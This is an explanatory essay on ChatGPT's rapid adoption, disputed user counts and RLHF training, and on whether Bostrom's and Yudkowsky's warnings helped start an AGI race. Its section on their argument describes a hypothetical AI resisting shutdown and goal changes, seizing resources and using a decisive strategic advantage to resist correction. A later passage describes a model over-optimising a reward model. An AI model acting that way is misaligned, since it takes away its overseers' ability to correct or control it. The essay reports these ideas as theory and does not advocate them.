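# Why ChatGPT spread so fast, and whether the warnings of Bostrom and Yudkowsky helped start the race to AGI

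## What was launched in 2022, and what had been warned of before

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that writes replies to whatever a person types. The San Francisco company OpenAI put it on the web on 30 November 2022, and within weeks it had tens of millions of users. Rival companies hurried to release their own products, and a contest among a few laboratories became an industry-wide race. By then a small group of writers had been warning for about twenty years that machines much cleverer than people could wipe out humanity. The best known were Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American theorist of AI, and Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher at Oxford. Since the launch, people have disputed why ChatGPT spread so fast, and whether the warnings helped create the companies in the race by persuading ambitious people that such machines were possible and enormously important.

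### ChatGPT on its first day

On its first day, ChatGPT was a free web page with a box to type in. OpenAI (2022) called it a "research preview" and said it was released to collect users' feedback. The company also ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credit for its paid services.

ChatGPT ran on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word, which can then write, answer questions and code. The model was from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022, months before the launch. The conversational format was newer. OpenAI's earlier model InstructGPT followed single instructions, and when someone asked it about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015, it wrote that Columbus was very excited to be there. Given the same question, ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus had died in 1506, and then played along.

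OpenAI trained both models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which teaches a model to produce answers that human raters prefer. For ChatGPT, trainers first wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. OpenAI then picked replies from trainers' conversations with the chatbot, generated several alternatives to each and had the trainers rank them. It used the rankings to build a reward model, a second program that scores a reply by how much people would probably like it. OpenAI then used an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization to adjust the chatbot towards higher scores, and repeated this process several times.

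People's preferences are only a loose guide to what is true. OpenAI admitted that this stage of training had "no source of truth" and that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers. It was also long-winded, partly because trainers had preferred longer replies.

Google also had chatbots of this kind. *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, The Decoder's news report on the launch, reported that DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, had trained a chatbot named Sparrow with human feedback but had decided not to release it for safety reasons. Google was trying out another, LaMDA, in a test environment.

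### The terms of the debate

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. "General" is a matter of degree. In *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"*, a podcast transcript published in 2018 by Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, he observed that bees build hives and beavers build dams, while a human can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly every intellectual task. Yudkowsky pictured humans contributing about as much to an economy with superintelligence as chimpanzees contribute to ours now. He and Harris both doubted that AI would ever match human ability exactly. A pocket calculator already beats everyone at arithmetic, and a general system that included one would be superhuman at arithmetic from the start.

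An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The term comes from Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, which sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. Even a world war would not count if humanity eventually recovered. The paper tentatively ranks "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth among the ways humanity could suddenly go extinct, behind deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone might switch off.

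Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. Yudkowsky describes a modest goal, an AI that can cure Alzheimer's disease without wrecking the rest of the world, and an ambitious one, an AI that does the right thing in general. RLHF is a practical alignment technique that pushes a model towards what raters approve of, which is often but not always close to what its makers intend.

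### Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Yudkowsky began as an enthusiast for superintelligent AI. In a mailing-list exchange in December 1998, Bostrom said he was not at all certain that a superintelligent being would be moral, and proposed building in strong moral drives, including a high value on human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He wrote that programmers should make the AI seek correct answers and leave morality to it, and that delay would only make things worse.

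On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky announced a programme to reach the Singularity by 2010. By this he meant the arrival of smarter-than-human minds. *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) proposed using open-source development to "spark the creation of an AI industry" as a step towards that goal. That same year he and two backers, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, now describes its original goal as accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

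His change of mind took about three years. In the autobiographical essay *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky traced it to a thought he had in 2000, that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life turned out to have no meaning. To fix what looked like a small hole in his theory, he had to work out how to write a morality into a machine, and the problem grew as he worked. By 2001 he had a book-length design, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which he presented as a way to make such a mind benevolent. He still thought of this as a precaution. According to another essay, *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he concluded only later that the AI he had designed in 1997 would "pointlessly wipe out the human species". He warned that he no longer remembered the order of events or even the years, but an index to the essays, *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, dates the final change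 to 2003.

Yudkowsky's fear of AI did not immediately lead him to oppose building it. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, records that the institute's tax filings described its mission until 2006 as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. From 2006 Yudkowsky wrote long series of blog posts on reasoning, morality and AI. These grew into LessWrong, a community blog where many people first encountered his argument. MIRI now wants all AI development to stop until someone solves the alignment problem.

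Bostrom came to the subject through academia. He studied philosophy, mathematics, logic and AI at Gothenburg, then physics and computational neuroscience. His friends included transhumanists, who hope to radically improve human biology and lifespans. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur. The institute worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement for its first few years, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of its earliest researchers. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risks in general, but the chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014), which became a bestseller.

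The journalist Tom Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman, who later became OpenAI's chief executive, praised the book in public. FHI closed in April 2024 after years of friction with Oxford's philosophy faculty, and Bostrom now works at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which he founded.

### Their argument, step by step

The argument begins by separating intelligence from goodness. Its standard form comes from *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent a machine is puts almost no limit on what its ultimate goal could be. A machine could use superhuman planning to count the grains of sand on a beach, or to fill the universe with paperclips.

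Bostrom argued that a highly intelligent machine might not act morally, even if there are moral facts and anyone who fully grasps them feels moved to act on them. The machine might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to grasp those facts. The young Yudkowsky had believed instead that a sufficiently intelligent being would see what is right and do it. Yudkowsky later challenged the economist Bryan Caplan, who doubted the wider argument, to name the steps he denied. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

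The thesis is only about what is possible, though. Judging how likely it is requires a further claim, that engineers will find it hard to give a machine the goal they intend. Yudkowsky has complained that the paperclip story, which he thinks he told first and which Bostrom put into a 2003 paper, obscures this difficulty. Nobody at a serious laboratory would ask for paperclips, but he fears that engineers will ask for something sensible and get a machine that pursues something else, as worthless to us as paperclips.

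Bostrom gave the name "instrumental convergence thesis" to the claim that agents with very different goals will behave in similar ways while pursuing them. An agent is usually more likely to achieve a future goal if it still exists to pursue it, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to stop people from rewriting its goals, because a later version with different goals would not pursue the original one. Steve Omohundro, whose work Bostrom built on, had argued in 2008 that advanced AIs would also seek resources. In Bostrom's 2002 example of how this could kill people, a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system, including the person who asked, into a calculating device.

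The argument assumes that an advanced AI will be an agent that pursues stable goals over a long period. Bostrom listed exceptions, such as an agent that changes its own goals so that others will trust it in a bargain. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, a reader called Roko objected that not every mind steers the world towards a fixed target, and gave his own as an example. In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2018) examined four possible weak points in the theory, including the messiness of human motives. ChatGPT, as launched in November 2022, was also very different from the agent in the theory, because it waited for a question and then answered it.

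The last step in the argument is that AI might improve very quickly. Yudkowsky credits the statistician I. J. Good with the phrase "intelligence explosion", meaning what might happen once an AI became clever enough to rewrite itself. In the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), its president wrote that when machines surpass people at designing AI, they can improve their own intelligence over and over, which could quickly produce vastly more intelligent agents. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that people have learned to live with most dangers by trial and error, but that an extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. If ability rises slowly, engineers can catch a machine with faulty goals while it is still weak. After a sudden jump, the first such machine might already have what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one project dominate the world.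 It would then have both a reason to resist correction and the means to do so.

This step is a forecast about the pace of a technology, and someone can accept everything before it and still expect time to fix mistakes. It is also awkward for anyone who wants to discourage people from building such machines, because a reader who believes the first superintelligence will decide the future may conclude either that nobody should build it or that the right people should build it first.

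### What "race" and "helped start" can mean

A race to AGI is a competition in which companies move faster or take fewer precautions because they fear a rival will build AGI first. Two companies competing for chatbot customers are in such a race only if that fear also drives them.

People date the start of the race either to the founding of OpenAI in 2015, which set up a second ambitious laboratory to rival DeepMind, or to the reaction to ChatGPT in late 2022 and 2023, when Microsoft, Google and others rushed to answer it. *Timeline of AI safety* favours the later date. It describes an "arms race" of AI tools in 2023, with ChatGPT as "a likely trigger", and treats the founding of OpenAI as an episode in the growth of concern about safety. The choice of date affects how far the warnings can be held responsible. *Superintelligence* came out a year before OpenAI began, and could easily have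 influenced readers who went on to found it. Any influence on the rush of 2023 would also have depended on the company's later decisions and the public's response to ChatGPT, either of which might have been different.

"Helped start" is just as ambiguous. In its weakest sense, it means that the warnings were among the reasons somebody took a step that led to the race. Letters, emails and sworn testimony can show that. A much stronger claim is that there would have been no race without the warnings. One believable alternative route to a race is enough to put this counterfactual in doubt. A third possibility is that the race was coming anyway and the warnings made it come sooner, by months or by many years.

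Evidence for one of these claims may do little to support the others. For example, a book can persuade a founder to act without changing when the race starts, if someone else was about to do the same thing for money.

The main dates, most of them from *Timeline of AI safety*, are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2000 | Yudkowsky publishes his plan to reach the Singularity, with 2010 as the target |
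| July 2000 | Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute |
| 2002 | Bostrom publishes his definition of existential risk |
| About 2003 | Yudkowsky completes his change of mind |
| 2005 | Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute |
| November 2006 | Overcoming Bias opens, the blog from which LessWrong grew |
| January 2011 | Demis Hassabis of the new company DeepMind speaks at FHI's first conference on AI |
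| 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI |
| 2014 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appears |
| 2015 | OpenAI begins, with the support of Musk and Altman |
| 2020 | OpenAI unveils GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT |
| 2021 | Dario and Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff start Anthropic |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2023 | Microsoft, Google and Anthropic compete with OpenAI; an open letter from the Future of Life Institute leads to wider calls for a pause; 28 countries sign a declaration on AI at Bletchley Park |

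## How fast ChatGPT spread, and how unusual that was

Most accounts of ChatGPT's growth say it reached one million users in five days and 100 million in two months. The first figure came from OpenAI, which had a reason to advertise it. The second is an outsider's estimate, and people with inside knowledge gave the New York Times a figure only about a third as large. Neither figure came with a precise definition of "user".

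### The first million

Altman announced ChatGPT's first million users in a Twitter post on 5 December 2022. *How popular is ChatGPT?*, the most careful check of the growth claims, found no source for the number except that post. AI Impacts, the group that published it, researches the pace of AI. It saw no strong reason to doubt the number, but called it an imprecise statement from one person with an incentive to promote a product. An article that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog credits the announcement to OpenAI's president instead, but either way the only source is the company.

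The number is probably a count of accounts, since people had to register before using ChatGPT. OpenAI could have counted accounts exactly, but someone who registered with two email addresses would appear twice, and someone who used it once would count as much as a daily user.

OpenAI's staff had expected far less. According to the same article, the launch was so quiet that many employees who had not worked on it did not notice it. One employee recalled that some of those who did know started a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. This is one person's recollection of an office game, but it suggests that people familiar with the product underestimated demand at least tenfold.

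### 100 million or 30 million?

The larger number became famous through a research note that the Swiss bank UBS published on 1 February 2023. *The A.I. revolution is here* (Bove, 2023) reported that UBS put ChatGPT at more than 100 million monthly active users little more than two months after launch. A monthly active user is someone who used the service at least once in the month.

UBS got this figure from Similarweb, not OpenAI, according to *How ChatGPT Managed to Grow Faster Than TikTok or Instagram* (Chow, 2023). Similarweb estimates how many people visit websites, partly by using browser extensions that record the browsing of the people who install them. It scales up from a sample to the whole population, so its estimate will be too high if the people in the sample are unusually keen on new technology. It may also count the same person twice, once at home and once at work. In early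 2023 OpenAI was also turning many visitors away with a notice that ChatGPT was at capacity, and anyone who saw only that notice had visited the site without using the chatbot.

AI Impacts came across claims that somebody had inferred the 100 million figure from another quantity, such as total visits, and that it might be too high. It found no source that had inferred the figure this way, and provisionally accepted it.

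The lower figure comes from two unnamed people "with knowledge of the figures", who told the New York Times that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day two months after its debut. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, considered this much more reliable than Similarweb's estimate. People who can see the company's own records should have better information than an outside firm, but the two sources did not say what period the 30 million covered. If it was the total number of accounts, 100 million people cannot have been using ChatGPT each month, because active users cannot outnumber accounts. If it was the number of weekly active users, both figures could be right.

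As a rough check, five million visits a day is about 150 million a month. That would be five visits each for 30 million people, which suggests that people were returning to the product. If there were 100 million users, the average would be one and a half, which would mean that most people visited once or twice.

In October 2025 Altman told OpenAI's developer conference that ChatGPT had had 100 million weekly users in 2023, according to Willison (2025), in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*. A weekly count is stricter than a monthly one because it omits many occasional users. But ChatGPT could have reached that figure during the year from either starting point, so it does not settle the matter. It is safe to say that ChatGPT had tens of millions of users by the end of January 2023, but anything more exact depends on which source one trusts.

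### How quickly it doubled

If ChatGPT grew from one million users on 5 December to 100 million on 31 January, the number of users doubled about 6.6 times in 57 days, or once every 8.6 days on average. If it had 30 million users on 31 January, the number doubled 4.9 times, or once every 11.6 days. The two sources' user counts differ by a factor of more than three, but the doubling times differ by only three days.

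The calculation probably mixes two measures, and choosing a different endpoint would not fix this. It starts with what were probably sign-ups and, in the 100 million case, ends with people active in one month. Someone who registered in December and lost interest by New Year would count as a sign-up but not as an active user. If many people did that, sign-ups grew faster than these doubling times suggest, and regular use may have grown more slowly. The average also gives little indication of how steady growth was. It could have come in bursts after news coverage or stalled whenever OpenAI ran out of computing capacity.

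### Was it a record?

UBS compared ChatGPT with TikTok, which took nine months to reach 100 million monthly users, and Instagram, which took about two and a half years. Its analysts wrote that they "cannot recall a faster ramp in a consumer internet app". AI Impacts thought this claim reasonable, but news outlets and makers of popular graphs presented it as an outright record.

To test the record, AI Impacts collected user numbers for the apps in one of those graphs and searched for fast-growing apps missing from it. The clearest omission was Pokémon GO, a 2016 mobile game that grew substantially faster than ChatGPT. Another was the Android version of Instagram, which passed one million users within a day, though many people had been waiting for it and it was only arguably a new product.

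The author acknowledged that this was a quick study, done in one or two days. It mixed monthly users with downloads where nothing better was available, and filled some gaps by assuming exponential growth between known points. AI Impacts found no date for Pokémon GO's first million or ChatGPT's first ten million, so the two apps' earliest days are hard to compare. At larger numbers, the gap between them was wide enough that modest errors would probably not reverse the order.

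Newer apps also had more people to reach, since the number of people online had grown rapidly for decades, and social networks made it easier for them to tell each other about a new service. AI Impacts therefore replotted the apps as shares of all internet users at the time. The newer ones still tended to rise more steeply, so the larger internet explains only part of the acceleration. ChatGPT does not hold the record on this measure either. It falls further behind Pokémon GO, because the online population grew between 2016 and 2022, though by less than a factor of two.

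Pokémon GO had a big advantage, however. It drew on a famous brand, and AI Impacts found months of excited press coverage before its release. OpenAI did no advance marketing for ChatGPT, and AI Impacts found no news articles that mentioned it before it came out. Pokémon GO's launch therefore shows how fast people take up something they have been waiting for, while ChatGPT's shows how fast they take up something they have never heard of. AI Impacts found ChatGPT's growth remarkable for an unknown product, and still described it as an outlier.

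AI Impacts also looked at the largest 24-hour audiences for YouTube videos, pay-per-view fights and video games. The biggest videos and games drew larger audiences than the most popular apps. The comparison is imperfect, because watching a video requires no account and one person can watch it several times, but it shows that very large audiences can form online within a day. It is much rarer for a new service to gain tens of millions of users and then keep growing for years.

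### The counts since then

OpenAI has since published its own figures, nearly always as weekly active users. dig.watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion* gives the counts for 2025, and OpenAI reported more than 900 million in early 2026. On 31 July 2026, according to CTV News, the company announced that its models reached more than a billion active users, but it did not name ChatGPT or specify a period. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, a post about its advertising business, gives more than a billion weekly users for ChatGPT.

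OpenAI's newest official count, given at a press briefing on 2 December 2026, is about 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). The company had already given the same rounded number on 29 September, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026).

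| Date | Users | What the number counts | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2022 | 1 million | Probably accounts | Altman |
| End of January 2023 | Over 30 million | Not stated | Two unnamed insiders |
| January 2023 | 100 million | Monthly active users | Similarweb, through UBS |
| 2023 | 100 million | Weekly active users | Altman |
| End of March 2025 | 500 million | Weekly active users | OpenAI |
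| August 2025 | 700 million | Weekly active users | OpenAI |
| October 2025 | Over 800 million | Weekly active users | Altman |
| February 2026 | Over 900 million | Weekly active users | OpenAI |
| July 2026 | Over 1 billion | Active users of OpenAI's models, period not stated | OpenAI |
| September and December 2026 | About 1.2 billion | Weekly active users | OpenAI |

ChatGPT's weekly user count doubled three times between 2023 and October 2025, or roughly once every eight months. Growth then slowed, and the count rose by half over the following year. Palazzolo and Woo, in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target*, reported that OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025. ChatGPT still reached a billion quickly by historical standards. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* puts Facebook's time to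 a billion users at eight and a half years, though Facebook started when far fewer people were online.

Comparisons with current rivals need more care because companies count users differently. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* gives Google's Gemini 950 million monthly users in July 2026, which is not directly comparable with ChatGPT's weekly count of nearly 1 billion. A company can also truthfully report different numbers of weekly users, depending on what it counts as use. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports that more than three million people gave Meta's AI agent at least one prompt a week, while more than four million used it in some way.

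### Trying it and using it

These totals don't measure how much each person uses ChatGPT. A weekly active user may ask it one question a week or work with it all day.

Browsing records give a better idea of how fast ChatGPT spread. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) used data from more than 200,000 American households that had let the measurement company Comscore record the browsing on their home computers. By the last quarter of 2023, a year after the launch, 9.3% of these households had opened ChatGPT, and a year later 16.3% had. Blank and colleagues also noticed that users in their sample generally started in the first months of 2023 or later, so the rush of December 2022 hardly appears in the data.

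ChatGPT took up only 0.14% of all browsing time in late 2023 and 0.40%, or about 14 seconds in every hour, in late 2024. That share almost tripled over the year, while the share of households that had tried ChatGPT rose by only three quarters. The average household that had tried it must therefore have increased the share of its browsing time spent on ChatGPT by something like 60%.

These figures understate total use because the data leave out phones and work computers. Surveys that Blank and colleagues cite give higher figures. The Pew Research Center found that 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT by July 2023 and 23% by February 2024, when only 12% had used it for a task at work. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed Americans in August and November 2024. About a third had used generative AI (programs that produce text, images or other content) outside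 work, but only 18% had used ChatGPT in the previous week.

Bick, Blandin and Deming also found that Americans had taken up generative AI faster than either the personal computer or the internet, counting from the first mass-market product of each kind, although at work it had spread only about as fast as the computer. This is stronger evidence of unusual speed than a comparison between apps, because it covers a whole technology over two years. The comparison is still uneven. A family that wanted a computer in the early 1980s had to buy an expensive machine, and one that wanted the internet in the 1990s needed a computer and a connection. By 2022 most Americans already had all the equipment ChatGPT required, and the chatbot itself was free.

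OpenAI's evidence suggests that people who keep using ChatGPT use it more over time. In July 2026 the company said that six months after signing up, users send about 50% more messages a day and use ChatGPT for almost twice as many kinds of work, according to the Chinese news site TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026). If OpenAI left out people who had quit by then, some of that increase would come from losing the least interested users.

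Payment is a firmer sign of commitment. OpenAI said in December 2026 that more than 100 million people, including business users, were paying for ChatGPT, or about one weekly user in twelve. In February it had reported over 50 million individual subscribers, and DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* adds that more than nine million business users were also paying then. The total therefore grew by about 70%, assuming OpenAI counted business users in the same way both times.

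Workplace use also kept growing long after firms first signed up. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied organisations that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large employers, and measured output in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time. Total output rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It rose nearly fourfold among firms that had adopted the product by June 2025, so about half of the growth came from existing customers. Use accelerated in early 2026 across firms that had joined at different times, which suggests a change in the product or its surroundings more than a fixed period of learning.

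All five researchers worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors, and nobody outside the company could easily repeat the analysis. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of how much people use the product, because a model that gives longer answers produces more tokens even if people ask no more questions. The American public companies that had adopted the product were much larger than those that had not, with a median of 2,934 employees against 424. The results describe what happened inside organisations that had chosen to pay, and cannot be generalised to the typical employer.

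Many readers associate the em dash, a long dash, with AI-written prose. Czuma (2026), in *em—ergence of the em—dash*, searched the discussion sections of 69,632 papers on medRxiv, a website where researchers post medical studies before peer review. The share containing at least one em dash stayed near 4% through 2023, with no jump when ChatGPT launched, then rose to 8.0% in 2024 and 20.3% in 2025.

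Czuma fixed the analysis plan in advance and included two tests that could have undermined the result. Em dash use did not change meaningfully across an arbitrary date in the years before ChatGPT, and it did not rise noticeably in acknowledgments or data statements, which authors have little reason to polish. Eight words that language models overuse also became more common in the papers' abstracts. The timing fits a tool that many people tried in 2023 and built into their work a year or two later, though none of this proves that AI caused the overall change or wrote any particular paper. The delay may be somewhat exaggerated, because papers take months to write and later models may have used the em dash more freely than the one OpenAI launched in 2022.

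## The view that the product itself explains the spread

The simplest explanation for ChatGPT's growth is that people found it useful. It was free, anyone who could type a question could use it, and it drafted letters, explained homework and fixed code within seconds.

However, OpenAI had been offering similar models to software developers for months without a comparable rush. Developers reached them through an API, a service that lets one program send text to another and get a reply. In a podcast interview, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Patel, 2024), the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman recalled that the company already had models that followed instructions. Schulman's team built ChatGPT and did not regard it as a breakthrough. Liam Fedus, a member of the team, told Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review, in a 2023 article with the same title, that they hadn't wanted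 to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance".

Anyone who credits the product with the spread has to explain what ChatGPT had that the developers' service lacked. The main candidates are its price, chat format, memory within a conversation and training.

### Price, chat and memory

OpenAI charged users of its developers' interface (API) by the amount of text they sent and received, and many had to wait for access. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that API users came from a waiting list during most of the project. The list had started with OpenAI's own employees, so it leaned towards people they knew. ChatGPT removed both the charge and the need to use the API at once, so its growth cannot show how much either had held people back.

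In August 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook, released a free web chatbot called BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States. It had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), as many as the largest GPT-3, and it could search the internet and remember earlier conversations. Its audience was far smaller than ChatGPT's. In November Meta released Galactica, a free model that wrote scientific text, and withdrew it within days after it generated false research. Free access was clearly not enough to attract an audience like ChatGPT's, and BlenderBot suggests that adding a chat window was not enough either. These comparisons are loose, because Meta's models also differed from OpenAI's in their training and in how well they wrote.

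A 2023 essay in The Conversation, by a researcher who studies how people use information technology, argues that the chat format helped ChatGPT spread. According to the essay, people mainly interact and judge each other's intelligence through conversation, so a chat window lets them feel that they are meeting an intelligent system. Neither the first GPT model, from 2018, nor OpenAI's image generator DALL-E caused such a stir on release. But these products differed from ChatGPT in more than their interface, since DALL-E makes pictures and the 2018 model was far weaker than GPT-3.5.

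Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, made a similar point in an interview with the venture capital firm a16z. She said people could collaborate with ChatGPT as if it were "a companion, a partner, or a co-worker", and her interviewer remarked that nobody has an API as a co-worker.

The chat format had a poor record before November 2022. ChatGPT's makers thought of chatbots as a backwater with no successful precedents, and discussed building a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding. Schulman argued for keeping the product broad. He said in his interview with Patel that Google's chatbots Meena and LaMDA typically played a character, were used for fun, and weren't built for practical jobs such as tidying up code. Nobody can tell whether LaMDA would have been popular anyway, because Google had not released it to the public.

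Requests from API customers had already shown demand for a general tool. When Ouyang and colleagues had contractors sort these requests, 45.6% were for a piece of writing, 12.4% were open questions, 11.2% were for ideas and only 8.4% were chat. A specialized tool, such as one for meetings, would have served few of these customers. ChatGPT put a chat window on a model that could handle nearly all of their requests, a combination no earlier chatbot had offered the public.

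Memory is harder to assess. A language model retains nothing between replies. ChatGPT appeared to remember because the software sent the model the earlier part of the conversation along with each new message. A user could follow up on a letter with "make it shorter" without pasting the letter in again. Developers could get the same effect through the API by resending the text themselves, so OpenAI had only made it automatic. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of the chat format, since a chatbot that forgot earlier messages could hardly hold a conversation.

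### How training turned a text predictor into an assistant

The strongest experimental evidence concerns training. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of a web page, which is a different task from doing what somebody asks. Ouyang and colleagues asked it, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more writing exercises. This was a sensible guess at what comes next on a page, because writing exercises often come in lists. InstructGPT, which they had made by training GPT-3 further, wrote the story. They chose the request to illustrate the difference, but they did not pick out the best replies.

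OpenAI made InstructGPT in the same three steps it later used for ChatGPT. For the first step, supervised fine-tuning, it hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test, and they wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts for GPT-3 to imitate. This step is laborious because people have to write every example.

Ranking answers is usually easier than writing them. In the second step the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. Nine replies yield 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. From these pairs the researchers trained the reward model, fitting its scores to this formula:

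Probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two replies have the same score, the predicted chance that a contractor prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring reply to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the contractors' choices as well as possible.

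The third step, in which an algorithm pushed the model towards higher scores, used about 31,000 further prompts and carried a danger. The reward model is only an approximation of human taste, and a model that pursues its score too hard will find odd replies that score highly and that nobody would like. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty that grew as the model moved away from the supervised version it had started from. For each reply the algorithm tried to maximise:

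Score − β × log(probability of the reply under the new model / probability under the supervised model)

The number β sets the size of the penalty for straying. The researchers also mixed in some of GPT-3's original text prediction because, without it, the model got worse at several standard tests, including translation from French. Training the largest InstructGPT with reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

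Contractors then compared the models' replies to prompts from customers who had supplied none of the training prompts. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, give or take three points. When the researchers began GPT-3's prompts with a carefully written introduction that included examples, that figure fell to 71%. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour searching for the best introduction. This result supports the claim that ChatGPT needed no skill to use. An expert could already get better answers from GPT-3 by writing a good introduction, but training improved the answers even more and spared everyone that effort.

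InstructGPT was also more reliable. In tasks where the answer should have come entirely from a text that the user supplied, its output included invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It still made simple mistakes, such as answering a question about why it is important to eat socks after meditating with several theories instead of rejecting the false premise.

The paper's best-known result is that contractors preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Later accounts disagree about which large model lost, although both the abstract and the main text identify it as plain GPT-3. The confusion comes from a chart showing how often each model beat a third one, a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with supervised fine-tuning, which served only as a common baseline. The small model had gone through both supervised fine-tuning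 and reinforcement learning, and plain GPT-3 through neither, so the comparison cannot show which method made the difference.

In a closer comparison from the paper, InstructGPT beat the supervised baseline, which was trained only to imitate examples, about 73% of the time. Training on rankings therefore improved the answers noticeably beyond what imitation had achieved with the examples OpenAI had.

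The contractors who judged the answers had also supplied the preferences that InstructGPT was trained on. When the researchers tested a separate group who had produced no training data, these people preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model is unlikely to have merely learned the tastes of a few individuals. But the second group came through the same hiring firms, and contractors paid to follow OpenAI's guidelines may not like what the public likes. Even the original contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

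### Would good examples have been enough?

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to the start of 2021. He was later accused of speeding up AI through this research, and he defended himself partly by arguing that it had mattered little to ChatGPT's success. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), he wrote that imitation "works nearly as well". He added in the comments that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on good dialogues using only supervised learning.

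He thought three other things mattered much more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to ordinary users, and had made it far easier to access. People had also failed to notice how much language models had improved since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 had been. In his view, ChatGPT exposed the gap between what people thought the models could do and what they could actually do, and something else, probably the release of GPT-4, would soon have exposed it anyway.

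Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, went too far when he replied that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. As Christiano pointed out in the same exchange, the underlying model had become significantly more capable between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Habryka's better argument was that rankings let a company control a chatbot's behaviour in ways he thought would be very laborious to teach through written examples, such as keeping it from saying controversial things. He believed that this had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano answered that their biggest problem was much weaker underlying models.

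The closest thing to a direct test is a comparison of two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and its successor, text-davinci-003. Other commenters on Christiano's post noted that text-davinci-002, available through the API, had learned by imitating the model outputs that people rated highest, whereas text-davinci-003 was trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. One commenter had little success getting interesting dialogue from text-davinci-002 and found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out. That is one person's impression, and ChatGPT differed from the older model in other ways too. The two davinci models may also have differed in more than RLHF, because OpenAI said it generally trained each model on the best data available at the time.

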